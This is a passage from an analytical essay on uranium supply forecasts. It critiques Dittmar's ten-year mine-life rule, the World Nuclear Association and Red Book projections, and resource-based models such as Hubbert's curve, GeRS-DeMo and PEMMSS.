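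Kazakhstan's output was harder to forecast because Dittmar lacked precise data for individual mines. More than 20 small deposits there produced 17.8 kt in 2010. The state company Kazatomprom expected 19.6 kt in 2011 and 20 kt in 2012, after which output would level off and never exceed 25 kt. Dittmar forecast 22 ± 2 kt a year until 2015. Using a published list of mines with their start-up dates and planned outputs, he estimated that production would then fall by about 1 kt a year. That gives 17 kt in 2020, 12 kt in 2025 and 7 kt in 2030.

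Dittmar did not publish the calculation mine by mine, but a rough check is possible. Kazakh output grew by 13.4 kt between 2005 and 2010. If the deposits behind that growth each stayed at their plateau for ten years, 13.4 kt of capacity would close between 2015 and 2020, and output would fall from 22 kt to less than 9 kt unless new mines opened. Dittmar therefore seems to have included about 8 kt from new mines in his figure of 17 kt, or to have assumed lives longer than ten years.

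The whole forecast, in kt a year, looks like this:

| | 2010, actual | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 17.8 | 22 ± 2 | 17 ± 2 | 12 ± 2 | 7 ± 2 | Company plans, then start-up dates and the rule |
| Canada | 9.8 | 9 ± 1 | 10 ± 2 | 10 ± 2 | 3 ± 2 | Cameco's plans, with the rule for Cigar Lake |
| Australia | 5.9 | 4 ± 1 | 6 ± 3 | 6 ± 3 | 6 ± 3 | Assumed pace of new projects |
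| Russia | 3.6 | 6 ± 2 | 6 ± 2 | 9 ± 3 | 9 ± 3 | Reserves and planned mines |
| All others | 16.6 | 17 ± 2 | 17 ± 2 | 17 ± 2 | 17 ± 2 | Assumed constant |
| World | 53.7 | 58 ± 4 | 56 ± 5 | 54 ± 5 | 41 ± 5 | Sum (the 2030 rows add up to 42) |

In Australia, Dittmar expected the existing mines to run down by about 2015. He expected eight smaller deposits, with combined reserves of about 80 kt, to replace them, along with an enlarged Olympic Dam after 2020. Under the ten-year rule, the eight deposits could together produce 8 kt a year, but he assumed their owners would spread the mining over decades. For Russia, he relied on reserves. The Krasnokamensk centre in Siberia had more than 100 kt left, enough for almost 30 years at its rate of 3.5 kt a year, and he added output from the planned Elkon mine.

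The largest assumption is in the row for all other countries. Dittmar applied the rule to one mine in this group, Langer Heinrich in Namibia, which opened in 2007 and which he expected to close around 2020. He also expected Niger's two mining centres, Arlit and Akouta, to decline after about 2016. But he assumed that new mines in these countries would exactly offset the losses, and held the total at 17 kt until 2030.

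Canada and Kazakhstan account for all of the decline after 2015. Together they lose 21 kt by 2030, while Australia and Russia gain 5 kt. The decline therefore comes from the part of the forecast that uses the ten-year rule. The parts that rest on other assumptions supply about three quarters of output in 2030.

The date of the peak depends on Kazakhstan's output. If the country's plateau of 22 kt had lasted until 2020, Dittmar's other figures would put the world peak in that year, at 61 kt. The 2009 Red Book gave him some support for an early decline. Using figures supplied by Kazakhstan, it showed the country's production capability peaking at 28 kt around 2015 and falling to 14 kt by 2025. With those figures in place of his own, the world peak rises to 64 kt but still comes in 2015.

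### What would count against the forecast

Dittmar described his figures as a likely upper limit because he expected delays and shortfalls at new mines. He gave a 95% probability that output in 2015 would be below 66 kt, his central figure plus twice the error. The same calculation gives limits of 66 kt for 2020, 64 kt for 2025 and 51 kt for 2030.

Output above these levels would be strong evidence against the forecast, but output below them would be only weak evidence for it, because a price slump could also keep production under the limits by closing mines with plenty of ore left. The peak date needs a separate test, since output could stay within the limits and still rise when Dittmar expected it to fall, as it would if the world produced 50 kt in 2015, 52 kt in 2020 and 54 kt in 2025. We can also test the ten-year rule on individual deposits, whatever happens to the world total. For example,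 if Cigar Lake held its full output for 15 years or more, that would be evidence against the rule.

Dittmar's reasons for calling the figures upper limits hold for 2015 but not for 2030. Mines that open late or run below their planned rate also tend to close later, so they reduce output at first and increase it afterwards. If Cigar Lake started in 2017 and produced 5 kt a year instead of 7, its 70 kt would last until 2031, and in 2030 it would supply 5 kt that the forecast leaves out. His rule avoids this by also reducing the total to ten times the lower rate, or 50 kt. But then the company would have to abandon 20 kt that the rule had earlier counted as extractable, and neither Dittmar's cost argument nor the equipment argument explains why it would.

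### Why he rejected the other forecasts

The World Nuclear Association's 2009 forecast put output at 70 kt in both 2015 and 2030, with a peak in 2025. Dittmar rejected the forecast because mine lives of 20 years or more did not fit his table of deposits. The table is evidence against a 20-year life for a typical deposit, but a mining centre can work several deposits in turn, and Rabbit Lake lasted far longer than 20 years. The objection holds only if the Association's "mines" are single deposits, or if the centres have no further deposits to move to.

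The Energy Watch Group, a German research network, had published a forecast in 2006 based on the half rule, which assumes that output can follow demand until half of a resource has been used. The forecast peak was 70–88 kt around 2025. Dittmar thought the group's resource figures were too high. He noted that the United States and Canada had reported about the same amount of reasonably assured resources, yet American mines produced at most a fifth as much as Canadian ones. This is weak evidence on its own, because Canada's ore is far richer and American mines might have had the uranium but been unable to compete. Dittmar presumed that with realistic resource data the group's forecast would have been closer to his.

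The Red Book's production capability was higher still, at 96–122 kt for 2015. Dittmar had a strong case against these figures. Mines produced about 54 kt in 2010, when governments put their capability at 70–75 kt, and earlier editions had been further off. Dittmar's 2011 update of *The Future of Nuclear Energy*, finished five months before the ten-year forecast, compared successive editions. The 2007 Red Book had expected capability of 81–96 kt in 2010, so about half of the new projects had been dropped from the figures within two years.

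Dittmar had already tried two methods of correcting for this exaggeration in the original *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009). One took 75% of the Red Book's figure. The other assumed that existing mines would keep producing at their current rate and that only half of the planned new capacity would open on time. The second method predicted 53–55 kt for 2010, and the actual figure was 53.7 kt. Applied to the 2009 Red Book, it gave 63–76 kt for 2015, higher than the 58 kt from the ten-year rule.

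One of Dittmar's methods had made a correct forecast, though only one year ahead. He had fitted the other to past data but had not yet tested it against later data. He preferred the second method, arguing that it alone was consistent with the mining record "by construction". Any rule fitted to a set of data will be consistent with that data, so that consistency gives little reason to trust the method for deposits outside the table.

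### Later versions

In his January 2011 update, Dittmar conceded that he had underestimated Kazakhstan, whose plans he had thought unrealistic, and said his view of the limits to uranium mining might need some revision. He still listed Kazakh output of 24 kt by 2015 among the "miracles" that could prevent a shortage. His June forecast was 22 ± 2 kt, so 24 kt was now within its margin of error.

The forecast changed very little after that. Dittmar published it in the journal *Science of the Total Environment* in 2013 with the same ten-year life and the same limits for 2015, 2025 and 2030. He also wrote a chapter on it for Ugo Bardi's book *Extracted* (CERN, 2014). The extract Bardi reprinted in January 2017 mixes his words with Dittmar's, but it repeats the 310 kt and 319 kt comparison and the 2015 peak of 58 ± 4 kt. Bardi added that Dittmar had recently told him the model seemed to be doing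 "pretty well". Dittmar does not appear to have published revised figures since.

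## The long-life view: industry and government lists of mines

The World Nuclear Association builds its main forecast from a list of individual mines, each with its own start date, output and closing date, and assumes no standard mine life. According to *The Nuclear Fuel Report* (2022), the association's summary of the 2021 edition, owners supply the projected output for about 90% of existing mines, through company announcements or replies to a questionnaire. A working group of members fills the gaps from public sources.

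### How the Association builds its forecast

To allow for late starts and optimistic plans, the Association delays the start dates and counts only part of the planned output. The size of each correction depends on how far a project has advanced. The table gives the corrections for the middle scenario (the Reference Scenario), with those for the Lower Scenario in brackets.

| Category | What qualifies | Years of delay added | Share of output counted |
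|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | Operating, counted on established reserves only | 0 (0) | 90% (85%) |
| Idled | Could restart within about one or two years | 2 (3) | 55–90% (40–55%) |
| Under development | Financed, with construction started | 2 (4) | 60–90% (30–50%) |
| Planned | Feasibility study and major approvals complete | 3 (5) | 60–90% (30–50%) |
| Prospective | Some feasibility work complete | 4 (7) | 50–90% (20–50%) |
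| Potential supply | Known resources, but no reliable date or volume | No date | Not counted |

Where the table gives a range, the Association uses the lower figure until 2030, then raises it gradually to the higher figure, which it uses from 2035. Suppose a company plans to open a 5 kt mine in 2026. In the Reference Scenario, the mine opens in 2029, counts as 3 kt in 2030 and reaches 4.5 kt in 2035. In the Lower Scenario, it opens in 2031 and never counts as more than 2.5 kt.

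The Association raises the shares over time because it expects growing demand and the closure of old mines to bring more projects into production. The forecast therefore applies its smallest discount to new mines in its final years, which forecasters know the least about.

Listed supply usually falls short of demand in later years. The Association fills the gap with "unspecified supply", which includes stockpiles, expansions beyond nominal capacity and the potential supply in the last row of the table. It assumes that supply will meet demand in the long run. Forecast output from the listed mines can therefore peak while forecast total production keeps growing.

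### The case for lives of twenty years or more

A company that owns a working mill has good reasons to keep it supplied with ore. It has already paid for the plant, roads and power lines, and it has trained workers and an operating licence. It may need only to extend its permits to mine another deposit nearby, whereas a new mine can take a decade or two to develop. A mill can outlast every deposit it was built for. Around 2010 the mines at McClean Lake in Saskatchewan had shut, but the owners kept the mill on standby to process ore from Cigar Lake, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

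Owners also turn resources into reserves while a mine is operating. According to the same article, Ranger's reserves were due to run out by about 2010, but further drilling had added enough to keep the mine going until about 2020. The mine lasted until January 2021, about five years longer than Dittmar had expected.

Rössing in Namibia opened in 1976 and works two large deposits and two smaller ones. When Dittmar wrote in 2011, the mine was planned to operate until about 2016, and perhaps until 2021. It still produced 2.1 kt in 2020, and the Association then expected it to close by 2030 unless the owners found more reserves. A forecast based on the closing date planned in 2011 would therefore have removed a large mine too soon. Rössing's history is still consistent with a ten-year life for single deposits, because the mine works several.

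These cases are good evidence that published closing dates are often too early, but weaker evidence that mines hold their plateau output for twenty years. In 2020 Olympic Dam and Four Mile produced 4.9 of Australia's 6.2 kt, which left at most 1.3 kt for Ranger, compared with its plateau of 3.8–4.8 kt. A forecast that kept Ranger at its plateau rate until 2021 would have had the right closing date but overestimated the mine's output.

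### The 2009 forecast

Dittmar took his figures for the Association's 2009 forecast from a graph on its website. The forecast peaks at 85 kt in 2025 and falls to 70 kt in 2030. The full report, *The Global Nuclear Fuel Market: Supply and Demand 2009–2030*, cost non-members £500.

The lifetime of "at least twenty years" is also Dittmar's description. Steve Kidd, then the Association's director of strategy and research, mentioned no standard life when he summarised the report in Nuclear Engineering International. He wrote that the drafting group used questionnaires, published material and its own judgement, and developed supply scenarios to match its demand scenarios. If the group worked as it did in 2021, the long lives came from adding up company plans.

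A 20-year mine life is still a plausible explanation for the forecast curve. If the Kazakh mines behind the 13.4 kt of growth from 2005 to 2010 each lasted 20 years, they would close between 2025 and 2030, when the forecast falls by 15 kt.

The Association probably intended the drop after 2025 to show how much output would have to come from mines that nobody had yet planned, rather than to predict that world production would peak that year. Its middle scenario had nuclear capacity reaching 600 GW in 2030. At Dittmar's figure of about 170 tU per gigawatt a year, those reactors would need roughly 100 kt, far more than the 70 kt in the graph. At the launch, Penny Buye of the mining company Cameco, who co-chaired the drafting group, said that production "needs to increase dramatically" (World Nuclear News, *More U mines needed as nuclear grows*).

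*Uranium Supplies Are Sufficient To Power Reactors Worldwide Through 2030* describes an earlier forecast by the Association that supports this reading. In the forecast's reference case, production would peak in 2015 and then decline slowly to 90% of the peak by 2030. By 2009 the Association had moved the forecast peak back ten years. A list of known projects always thins out towards the end of the forecast period, and companies add new projects before the next edition.

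Another projection from about the same time, Nuclear Engineering International's *World uranium supply and requirements*, counted mines at 90% of nominal capacity from 2010 onwards. Its figures, converted from pounds of uranium oxide, are about 75 kt in 2015, a peak of 79 kt in 2020 and 70 kt in 2030. It ends at the same level as the Association's forecast but peaks five years earlier. In lists of this kind, the date of the peak seems less reliable than the general level of output.

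### Production capability in the Red Book

The Red Book has higher figures because it asks governments how much their mining centres could produce in favourable conditions, given their plant and available ore. The mines' owners may choose to produce less. Dalton reported, for example, that in August 2025 Kazatomprom cut its production plan for 2026 by about 10% because it thought the market did not justify full output. The cut lowered expected output but did not change the mines' capacity.

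The Red Book gives two totals for capability. The lower total covers existing centres, including closed ones that could easily restart, and committed centres, which are under construction or have a firm decision to build. The higher total adds planned centres, which have a feasibility study but no commitment to build, and prospective centres, which have enough known ore to support a mine but no construction plans. For both totals, the 2009 edition assumed that centres could draw on reasonably assured and inferred resources costing up to $130 per kilogram.

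That edition, NEA and IAEA's *Uranium 2009* (2010), put capability in 2015 at 96 kt for existing and committed centres and at 122 kt with planned and prospective ones. Eleven of the 21 countries in the table, including Namibia, the United States and Uzbekistan, reported no projection, so agency staff estimated theirs from earlier editions and company reports. Those estimates account for about a fifth of the lower total for 2015 and a quarter of the higher one. Staff assumed that Pakistan and Romania would each mine enough uranium to fuel their own reactors, although neither had identified enough to do so. In the 2024 edition, staff still wrote 14 of the 62 country reports, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency.

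Governments also seem to have made very different assumptions about how long their mines would last. Canada reported that its existing and committed centres could produce 17.7 kt a year from 2015 to 2035. Interpolating between the reported years gives a total of about 440 kt from 2010 to 2035, or 91% of the uranium Canada had identified at up to $130 per kilogram. Some of that uranium was in deposits without a mine, and some was only inferred. Kazakhstan's figures fall from 28 kt in 2015 to 5 kt in 2035 and use only about 69% of its identified resources. Canada's figures make almost no allowance for depletion, while Kazakhstan's imply that mines will close with plenty of uranium left in the country. A world total that adds these figures together therefore combines inconsistent assumptions about mine life.

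The two agencies warned that "full capability is rarely, if ever achieved". Output was 75% of existing and committed capability in 2003, 84% in 2005 and 76% in 2007. For 2010, Dittmar put the ratio at 77%, or 71% with planned and prospective centres included.

Most of the 2010 gap came from three countries:

| | Existing and committed capability, 2010 | Output, 2010 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 18.0 kt | 17.8 kt | 0.99 |
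| Canada | 16.4 kt | 9.8 kt | 0.60 |
| Australia | 9.7 kt | 5.9 kt | 0.61 |
| South Africa | 4.9 kt | 0.6 kt | 0.12 |
| World | 70.2 kt | 53.7 kt | 0.77 |

Canada, Australia and South Africa together accounted for almost 15 kt of the 16.5 kt world shortfall. South Africa recovers uranium mainly as a by-product of gold, so its uranium output depends largely on how much gold ore its companies mine and how rich that ore is.

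### Dittmar's two corrections

Dittmar called both of his corrections rough guesses. The first multiplies capability by 0.75, and the second counts half of new capacity. The lower capability total for 2015 is 26 kt above its 2010 level, so the second correction adds half of that increase, 13 kt, to the 50 kt mined in 2009, giving a forecast of 63 kt.

| Forecast, in kt | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
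|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association, 2009 | 70 | 80 | 85 | 70 |
| Nuclear Engineering International | 75 | 79 | 77 | 70 |
| Red Book 2009, capability | 96–122 | 98–141 | 80–129 | 75–119 |
| Capability × 0.75 | 72–91 | 74–106 | 60–97 | 57–89 |
| 50 kt plus half of new capability | 63–76 | 64–85 | 55–77 | 53–72 |

Scaling by 0.75 works for the 2010 world total because the national errors cancel. It would have given 13.5 kt for Kazakhstan, which produced 17.8 kt, and 3.6 kt for South Africa, which produced 0.6 kt. The scaling is therefore unreliable if production shifts towards countries whose figures are more or less realistic than average.

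The 0.75 factor is also probably too generous for forecasts several years ahead, because it comes from comparing output with capability figures compiled only about a year earlier. Output in 2010 was 56–66% of the capability that the 2007 edition had projected. Applying those ratios to the 2009 edition's figures for 2015 gives about 64–68 kt, well below the 72–91 kt that Dittmar got with 0.75.

Counting half of new capability accounts for late projects more directly, but it understates the effect of closures because it halves those losses too. Existing and committed capability falls by 23 kt between 2020 and 2030, while the forecast falls by only 11 kt, from 64 to 53. The formula also assumes that the mines of 2009 can keep producing 50 kt a year for two decades, which conflicts with Dittmar's own ten-year rule. The method is more useful for the first few years of a forecast, when few mines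 close.

Later editions of the Red Book have kept the distinction between capability and output. The 2024 edition found that existing and committed mines could meet low demand through 2031 if they operated "near their stated production capacity", according to World Nuclear News' *Invest now to secure long-term uranium future, Red Book says*. With high demand, it projected a shortfall by about 2027. In either case, the shortfall would come sooner if mines fell as far below their stated capacity as they did in the 2000s. According to World Nuclear News, the 2026 edition says that large resources do not by themselves guarantee supply.

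### Today's mines to 2040

In 2025 the Association projected that output from today's mines would halve between 2030 and 2040. The tonnages can be estimated from shares of demand published by oEnergetice.cz. Existing mines supply about 63 kt in 2025. In 2040 they cover 16% of the 204 kt needed in the Upper Scenario, or about 33 kt, and 26% of the 107 kt needed in the Lower Scenario, or about 28 kt. For output to halve over the decade, it must be around 55–65 kt in 2030. The Association therefore seems to expect today's mines to roughly hold their output until 2030 and then decline quickly.

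The two estimates for 2040 differ by about 15%. The 2021 edition's corrections would produce almost exactly that difference, because by 2040 they include 100% of existing mines' planned output in the Upper Scenario and 85% in the Lower. If the 2025 edition used the same corrections, its scenarios assume the same closing dates for existing mines and differ only in how fully the mines operate, so the range between them would not reflect uncertainty about the closing dates.

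The International Atomic Energy Agency forecasts a similar fall in its *Nuclear Technology Review 2026*, but this may not be independent confirmation, since both organisations depend on what mine owners say about their plans.

The Agency says the world will also need new mines, expansions, life extensions and restarts of idled mines, as Times of Oman reported. In the Association's 2021 method, an extension that an owner has studied can appear under mines in development, planned mines or prospective mines. An extension based on resources that need more work goes into potential supply, with no date. The curve for existing mines excludes both kinds of extension, even when the ore would go through the same mill.

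In the 2021 edition, the Association expected Cigar Lake, Rössing and Arlit in Niger, which together produced nearly 17% of the world's uranium in 2020, to close by 2030 unless their owners found more reserves. According to World Nuclear News, the Association now expects, in its 2025 report, that the top-producing mines will run out in the 2030s. This suggests that at least some closing dates have moved, perhaps because of extensions.

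The curves also leave out mines that companies are only now starting to build. A digest of industry news by Uzbekistan's state uranium company, Navoiyuran (2026), mentions two in Saskatchewan. Phoenix, part of the Wheeler River project, should begin production by mid-2028. Rook I has approval for construction and could produce up to 30 million pounds of uranium oxide a year at first, or about 11.5 kt of uranium. That would replace about a third of the output that today's mines are likely to lose by 2040, if the mine opens on time and sustains its initial rate until then. Expansions could add more. In November 2026, the World Nuclear Association's news service reported that Uzbekistan plans to double its production by 2030.

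## Forecasts built on the size of the resource

A list of mines runs short of named projects after ten or twenty years. Forecasters who want to look further ahead often start from the ultimately recoverable resource, which is the total amount of a mineral that a country or the world will ever mine, including past production. They then work out how output must rise and fall to use it up. Nobody can know this total until mining has ended, so forecasters usually estimate it by adding published resources to past production.

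### Hubbert's curve

The best-known method comes from the American geophysicist M. King Hubbert. It assumes that cumulative production follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which makes yearly output a symmetric bell. If U is the ultimately recoverable resource, Q the amount already mined and r a growth rate, yearly output is

P = rQ(1 − Q/U)

While the amount extracted so far, Q, is small, output grows at nearly r a year. As Q approaches the total, U, output falls toward zero. Output peaks at rU/4 a year, when miners have extracted half of the total. If they have extracted Q₀ so far, the peak is (1/r) ln(U/Q₀ − 1) years away.

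For uranium, the choice of resource class moves the forecast peak by more than a decade. By the end of 2005, miners had extracted about 2.3 million tonnes (Mt) and were producing 42 kt a year. Adding the 3.3 Mt of reasonably assured resources then listed at up to $130 per kilogram gives U = 5.6 Mt. If the curve matches output in 2005, it peaks about 12 years later. Including inferred resources raises U to 7 Mt and delays the peak to 26 years after 2005.

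Neither curve matches past production. Both show it rising steadily to 42 kt, but Dittmar put world output at almost 70 kt a year around 1980. Some forecasters handle such histories by adding several bell curves together, which gives them more constants to fit.

Forecasts for lead show how widely results can vary with the assumed total. *Global Projection of Lead-Zinc Supply from Known Resources* (Mohr, Giurco and colleagues, 2018) compares its own forecast with others, including two by Roper, who added several curves together, and one by Calvo and colleagues, who used a single curve.

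| Lead forecast | Total ever mined | Peak year | Highest yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roper, low | 340 Mt | Before 2020 | 5.5 Mt |
| Roper, high | 430 Mt | Before 2020 | 7 Mt |
| Mohr and colleagues | 597 Mt | 2025 | 7.4 Mt |
| Calvo and colleagues | 2,300 Mt | 2128 | 9 Mt |

Calvo and colleagues used the US Geological Survey's figure of 2,000 Mt for remaining lead. An earlier review of individual deposits had found at least 226 Mt.

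Forecasts with similar totals can still put the peak at different dates. Mohr and Evans (2009), in *Forecasting coal production until 2100*, compared two coal forecasts with totals of about 1,100–1,200 billion tonnes. One used a single curve for the world and put the peak in 2050, while the other used a separate curve for each country and type of coal and put it in 2025.

Forecasters can also estimate U from production figures alone. Dividing the formula by Q gives P/Q = r(1 − Q/U), so a plot of P/Q against Q is a straight line. They plot past years and extend the line to zero, where Q = U. Mohr and Evans used this technique, called Hubbert linearisation, to estimate U for coal at 700 billion tonnes. When they instead added reserves to past production, they got 1,243 billion.

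They also checked whether real production curves are symmetric. In countries where coal output had already peaked, it fell on average about two percentage points a year faster than it had risen. The standard deviation across countries was about six points, so the curves had no typical shape.

### The half rule

The half rule, under which output follows demand until miners have used half of a resource R, is simpler. If output starts at P and grows at a rate g, production over the next t years is (P/g)(e^(gt) − 1). Setting this equal to R/2 gives the date of the peak:

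t = (1/g) ln(1 + gR/2P)

If annual production (P) is 50 kt, its growth rate (g) is 2% a year and the resource (R) is 3.3 Mt, the peak is 25 years away. Doubling the resource to 6.6 Mt delays the peak to 42 years away rather than 50, because growing output uses up the added resource faster.

| Growth in demand | R = 3.3 Mt | R = 6.6 Mt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 years | 66 years |
| 2% a year | 25 years | 42 years |
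| 5% a year | 19 years | 29 years |

The height of the peak is P + gR/2, or 83 kt for the smaller resource at 2% growth and 116 kt for the larger.

The results also depend on whether the halfway point includes past production. Here R is the uranium still in the ground, but Hubbert's midpoint also counts what has already been mined. With 2.3 Mt mined and 3.3 Mt left, half of the total is 2.8 Mt, so production would peak after another 0.5 Mt. At 2% growth, that would take nine years instead of 25.

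The rule implies a mine life, although the formula does not include one. In the 25-year case, 1.65 Mt is left at the peak, enough for 20 years of output at 83 kt a year. If companies could open every deposit as soon as demand required it, output would fall only once no undeveloped deposits remained. The mines still open would then hold 20 years of output only if each had been designed to last about 36 years. If mines lasted 20 years, the peak would come after 32 years, and if they lasted ten, after 37. With a fixed resource, shorter mine lives make the peak later because companies commit less ore for each tonne of yearly output. Dittmar's short mine lives brought the peak forward only because they also reduced each mine's yield.

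The Energy Watch Group's uranium forecast, *Uranium Resources and Nuclear Energy* (Zittel and Schindler, 2006), makes three projections, from resources of 1.9, 3.3 and 4.7 Mt. The smallest figure covers reasonably assured resources below $40 per kilogram, which Zittel and Schindler equated with proved reserves. The second includes all reasonably assured resources up to $130 per kilogram, and the third adds inferred resources up to the same cost. Reactors needed 67 kt a year, of which about 25 kt came from stockpiles that Zittel and Schindler expected to run out within ten years. They thought shortages were likely before 2020 if companies could mine only the smallest amount. With the largest, a shortage could "at best be delayed until about 2050".

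The half rule is Dittmar's description of this forecast, but Zittel and Schindler wrote that they extrapolated each country's production according to its available resource. The rule would give a later peak than theirs if applied to the whole world. Interpolating between the figures Dittmar lists for the forecast gives total production of 1.2–1.3 Mt from 2005 to 2025, well under half of either 3.3 or 4.7 Mt.

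The country-by-country method probably explains the difference. At 2005 rates, Canada would have used half of its identified uranium in 19 years, Australia in 60 and Kazakhstan in 94. Once Canadian output starts to fall, the world total can keep growing only if countries such as Australia and Kazakhstan expand fast enough. The forecast date of the peak therefore depends on how quickly the forecaster assumes they will expand.

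### GeRS-DeMo: a resource divided into idealised mines

Steve Mohr developed the Geologic Resources Supply-Demand Model, or GeRS-DeMo, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Newcastle in Australia. Like Hubbert's curve, the model starts from the total size of the resource, but it calculates yearly production by adding up the output of individual mines.

The user first enters an ultimately recoverable resource for each country or region. For lead and zinc, Mohr and colleagues took most of these values from the review of individual deposits. For a few countries with production but no published resources, they estimated the values by Hubbert linearisation.

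The idealised mines have the four-year ramp-up and run-down that Nickless and colleagues used. A mine's life depends on the year t in which it opens:

L(t) = (L_H + L_L)/2 + [(L_H − L_L)/2] × tanh[0.037(t − 1960)]

L_L is the shortest mine life and L_H the longest. If these were 20 and 40 years, a mine opened in 1910 would last about 20 years, one opened in 1960 would last 30, and one opened in 2010 almost 40. A similar formula sets each mine's yearly output, which also rises over time as equipment improves.

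Mine life therefore has no single value in GeRS-DeMo. Mohr and colleagues adjusted the two limits for each country until the model reproduced past production. Different combinations of mine life, output and opening dates can produce similar national production curves, so the fit does not measure how long mines last.

Next, the model decides when mines open. It compares the cumulative production Q with the amount of mineral that open and exhausted mines should together have contained by then:

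Q_E = Q₁ + (Q_T − Q₁) × (1 − e^(−kQ/Q_T)) / (1 − e^(−k))

Q_T is the region's total resource, Q₁ is the content of its first mine, and k is a constant fitted to past output. The model adds mines until their combined content exceeds Q_E. For example, if a region has 100 Mt, its first mine holds 5 Mt, and k is 3, then mines containing half of the resource must have opened by the time production reaches 20 Mt.

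The model shortens a mine's assumed life when too little of the resource remains. In an example from Mohr and colleagues, a country has a resource of 100 Mt, and its first mine produces 1 Mt a year for 40 years. A later mine should produce 2 Mt a year for 50 years, but only 60 Mt remains, so the model cuts its life to 30 years. For the same reason, assuming a longer mine life does not increase the total amount of metal that can be mined.

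The lead and zinc forecasts use the model's static mode, which assumes that buyers will take whatever the mines produce. In the dynamic mode, demand depends on population and use per person. When demand is strong, some mines double their output, which halves their remaining lives, so a mine with 20 years left at 5 kt a year then has 10 years left at 10 kt a year. When demand is weak, mines close and restart later.

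A revised forecast for the former Soviet Union shows that results respond unevenly to changes in the estimated size of the resource. In *Projecting the global impact of fossil fuel production*, Mohr, Wang and colleagues (2021) updated a 2015 forecast of the region's coal, oil and gas production with new resource figures and more detail by country and province. The totals below are in exajoules (EJ), a unit of energy.

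| Scenario | Total, 2015 forecast | Total, 2021 forecast | Peak, 2015 forecast | Peak, 2021 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7,896 EJ | 7,068 EJ | 1988 | 2027 |
| Best guess | 9,818 EJ | 21,416 EJ | 1988 | 2087 |
| High | 19,106 EJ | 27,698 EJ | 2083 | 2082 |

In the best-guess case, the total more than doubled and the peak moved by 99 years. In the high case, the total rose by 45%, but the extra fuel raised the peak and hardly changed its date. In the low case, the peak moved 39 years later even though the total fell. The height of that peak changed only from 70 to 73 EJ a year, so a small change in the curve was probably enough to make a later year the highest.

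GeRS-DeMo does not include prices, and it assumes a mine's metal output stays steady even though ore grades often fall. Mohr and colleagues accepted these limits in the lead and zinc study. They presented their peak dates as what known resources would allow, and expected the peaks to move later as companies found more ore.

Such discoveries can quickly make a forecast out of date. *Resource Criticality and Commodity Production Projections* (Giurco, Mohr and colleagues, 2012) used the model to predict that Australian lithium output would peak in 2015 at 15.8 kt a year. Australian mines have since produced several times that amount in a year.

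### PEMMSS: new deposits and no fixed total

A newer model, PEMMSS, is meant to include undiscovered deposits. Northey (2023) introduced it in the journal article *Primary Exploration, Mining and Metal Supply Scenario (PEMMSS) model*, and Northey and Giurco described how it works in *Evaluating Long-Term Co-Product Mineral Supply and Exploration Interdependencies using the Pemmss Model*.

The user supplies a path for future demand. Each year the model ranks the mines by value and uses their output to meet demand. If output falls short, the model develops known deposits, after a delay that varies by region. It can also generate new deposits, either at a steady background rate or when demand would otherwise go unmet. It draws each new deposit's region, type, tonnage and grade from probability distributions. Existing mines can also gain ore, often at a slightly lower grade, and a rich discovery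 can push poorer mines out of production.

PEMMSS can derive a mine's capacity from its ore tonnage, using a relation such as Taylor's rule. Dividing the tonnage by the capacity then gives the mine's life. If capacity grew with the three-quarter power of tonnage, a deposit with 16 times as much ore would have eight times the capacity and last twice as long. GeRS-DeMo instead sets life and output first and calculates the tonnage from them.

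Because exploration keeps adding ore, the total is not fixed and output does not have to fall at a halfway point. The uncertainty lies instead in the assumptions about discovery. Northey and Giurco showed results for four invented metals under three demand paths, using 1,000 runs either in total or for each path. The supply of the two by-product metals varied widely between runs, depending on which deposits were discovered. They were still calibrating the model for copper, nickel, lead and zinc, so they had no forecast of real production to test.

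### How much of the estimated uranium gets mined

If Dittmar is right that miners usually recover 50–70% of the original estimate, every resource-based peak would come earlier. Cutting R from 3.3 to 2 Mt in the half-rule example moves the peak from 25 years away to 17.

The table gives Dittmar's figures in kt. For the first nine countries, the last column adds the reasonably assured resources up to $130 that Zittel and Schindler list for the end of 2004. For the United States and South Africa, it uses Dittmar's figures for remaining resources.

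| Country | Original estimate | Mined | Share mined | Share mined or still reasonably assured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 334.5 | 219.5 | 66% | 67% |
| Czech Republic | 233.4 | 109.4 | 47% | 47% |
| France | 110.8 | 76.0 | 69% | 69% |
| Bulgaria | 49.1 | 16.4 | 33% | 45% |
| Romania | 37.1 | 18.4 | 49% | 58% |
| D.R. Congo | 33.5 | 26.5 | 79% | 83% |
| Hungary | 32.8 | 21.1 | 64% | 64% |
| Gabon | 27.9 | 25.4 | 91% | 108% |
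| Spain | 26.4 | 5.0 | 19% | 38% |
| United States | 1,651.8 | 366.8 | 22% | 51% |
| South Africa | 444.2 | 157.4 | 35% | 79% |

The first nine countries together mined 58% of the uranium they were originally estimated to have, so the claim holds as an average. But only Germany, France and Hungary individually mined between 50 and 70%, and the shares range from 19% in Spain to 91% in Gabon. Germany and the Czech Republic account for almost two thirds of the estimated uranium, so they largely determine the average.

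Dittmar counted remaining resources for the United States and South Africa but not for the other countries. Counting them for every country doubles Spain's share and raises Gabon's above 100%, so the original estimate was too low.

The comparison also seems to mix two kinds of tonnage. Dittmar calls the original American figure an "in-place" estimate, meaning all the uranium in the rock. The Red Book's reasonably assured resources are recoverable amounts, so the reporting country should already have subtracted losses in mining and milling. Dividing recoverable uranium by in-place uranium would give less than 100% even if miners worked every deposit to the end.

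Processing losses explain only part of the gap. Zittel and Schindler quote yields of about 90% for ore containing 0.1% uranium oxide and 85% for ore containing 0.05%. If the original estimates for all nine countries were in-place figures, correcting for such yields would raise the average from 58% to about 65–69%. Allowing for ore that miners left behind would raise it a little more. The remaining third of the estimated uranium either did not exist or was uranium that nobody chose to mine.

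Dittmar attributed the closures to depletion and environmental reasons, but the timing suggests that politics and markets mattered too. European output stayed near 10 kt a year until about 1990 and fell below 1 kt by 2000. Mines in different countries and kinds of rock would be unlikely to run out of ore in the same decade. More than four fifths of the uranium mined in the table's European countries came from Germany, where most mines were in the East, and from other Eastern bloc countries. The Eastern bloc governments had wanted uranium for Soviet weapons and reactors. Zittel and Schindler, who also expected shortages, thought that the release of military uranium after the Cold War at least partly caused the fall in world output. The shares in the table therefore reflect early closure as well as geological error, so they do not show how much a mine would yield if its owner had reason to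 keep it open.

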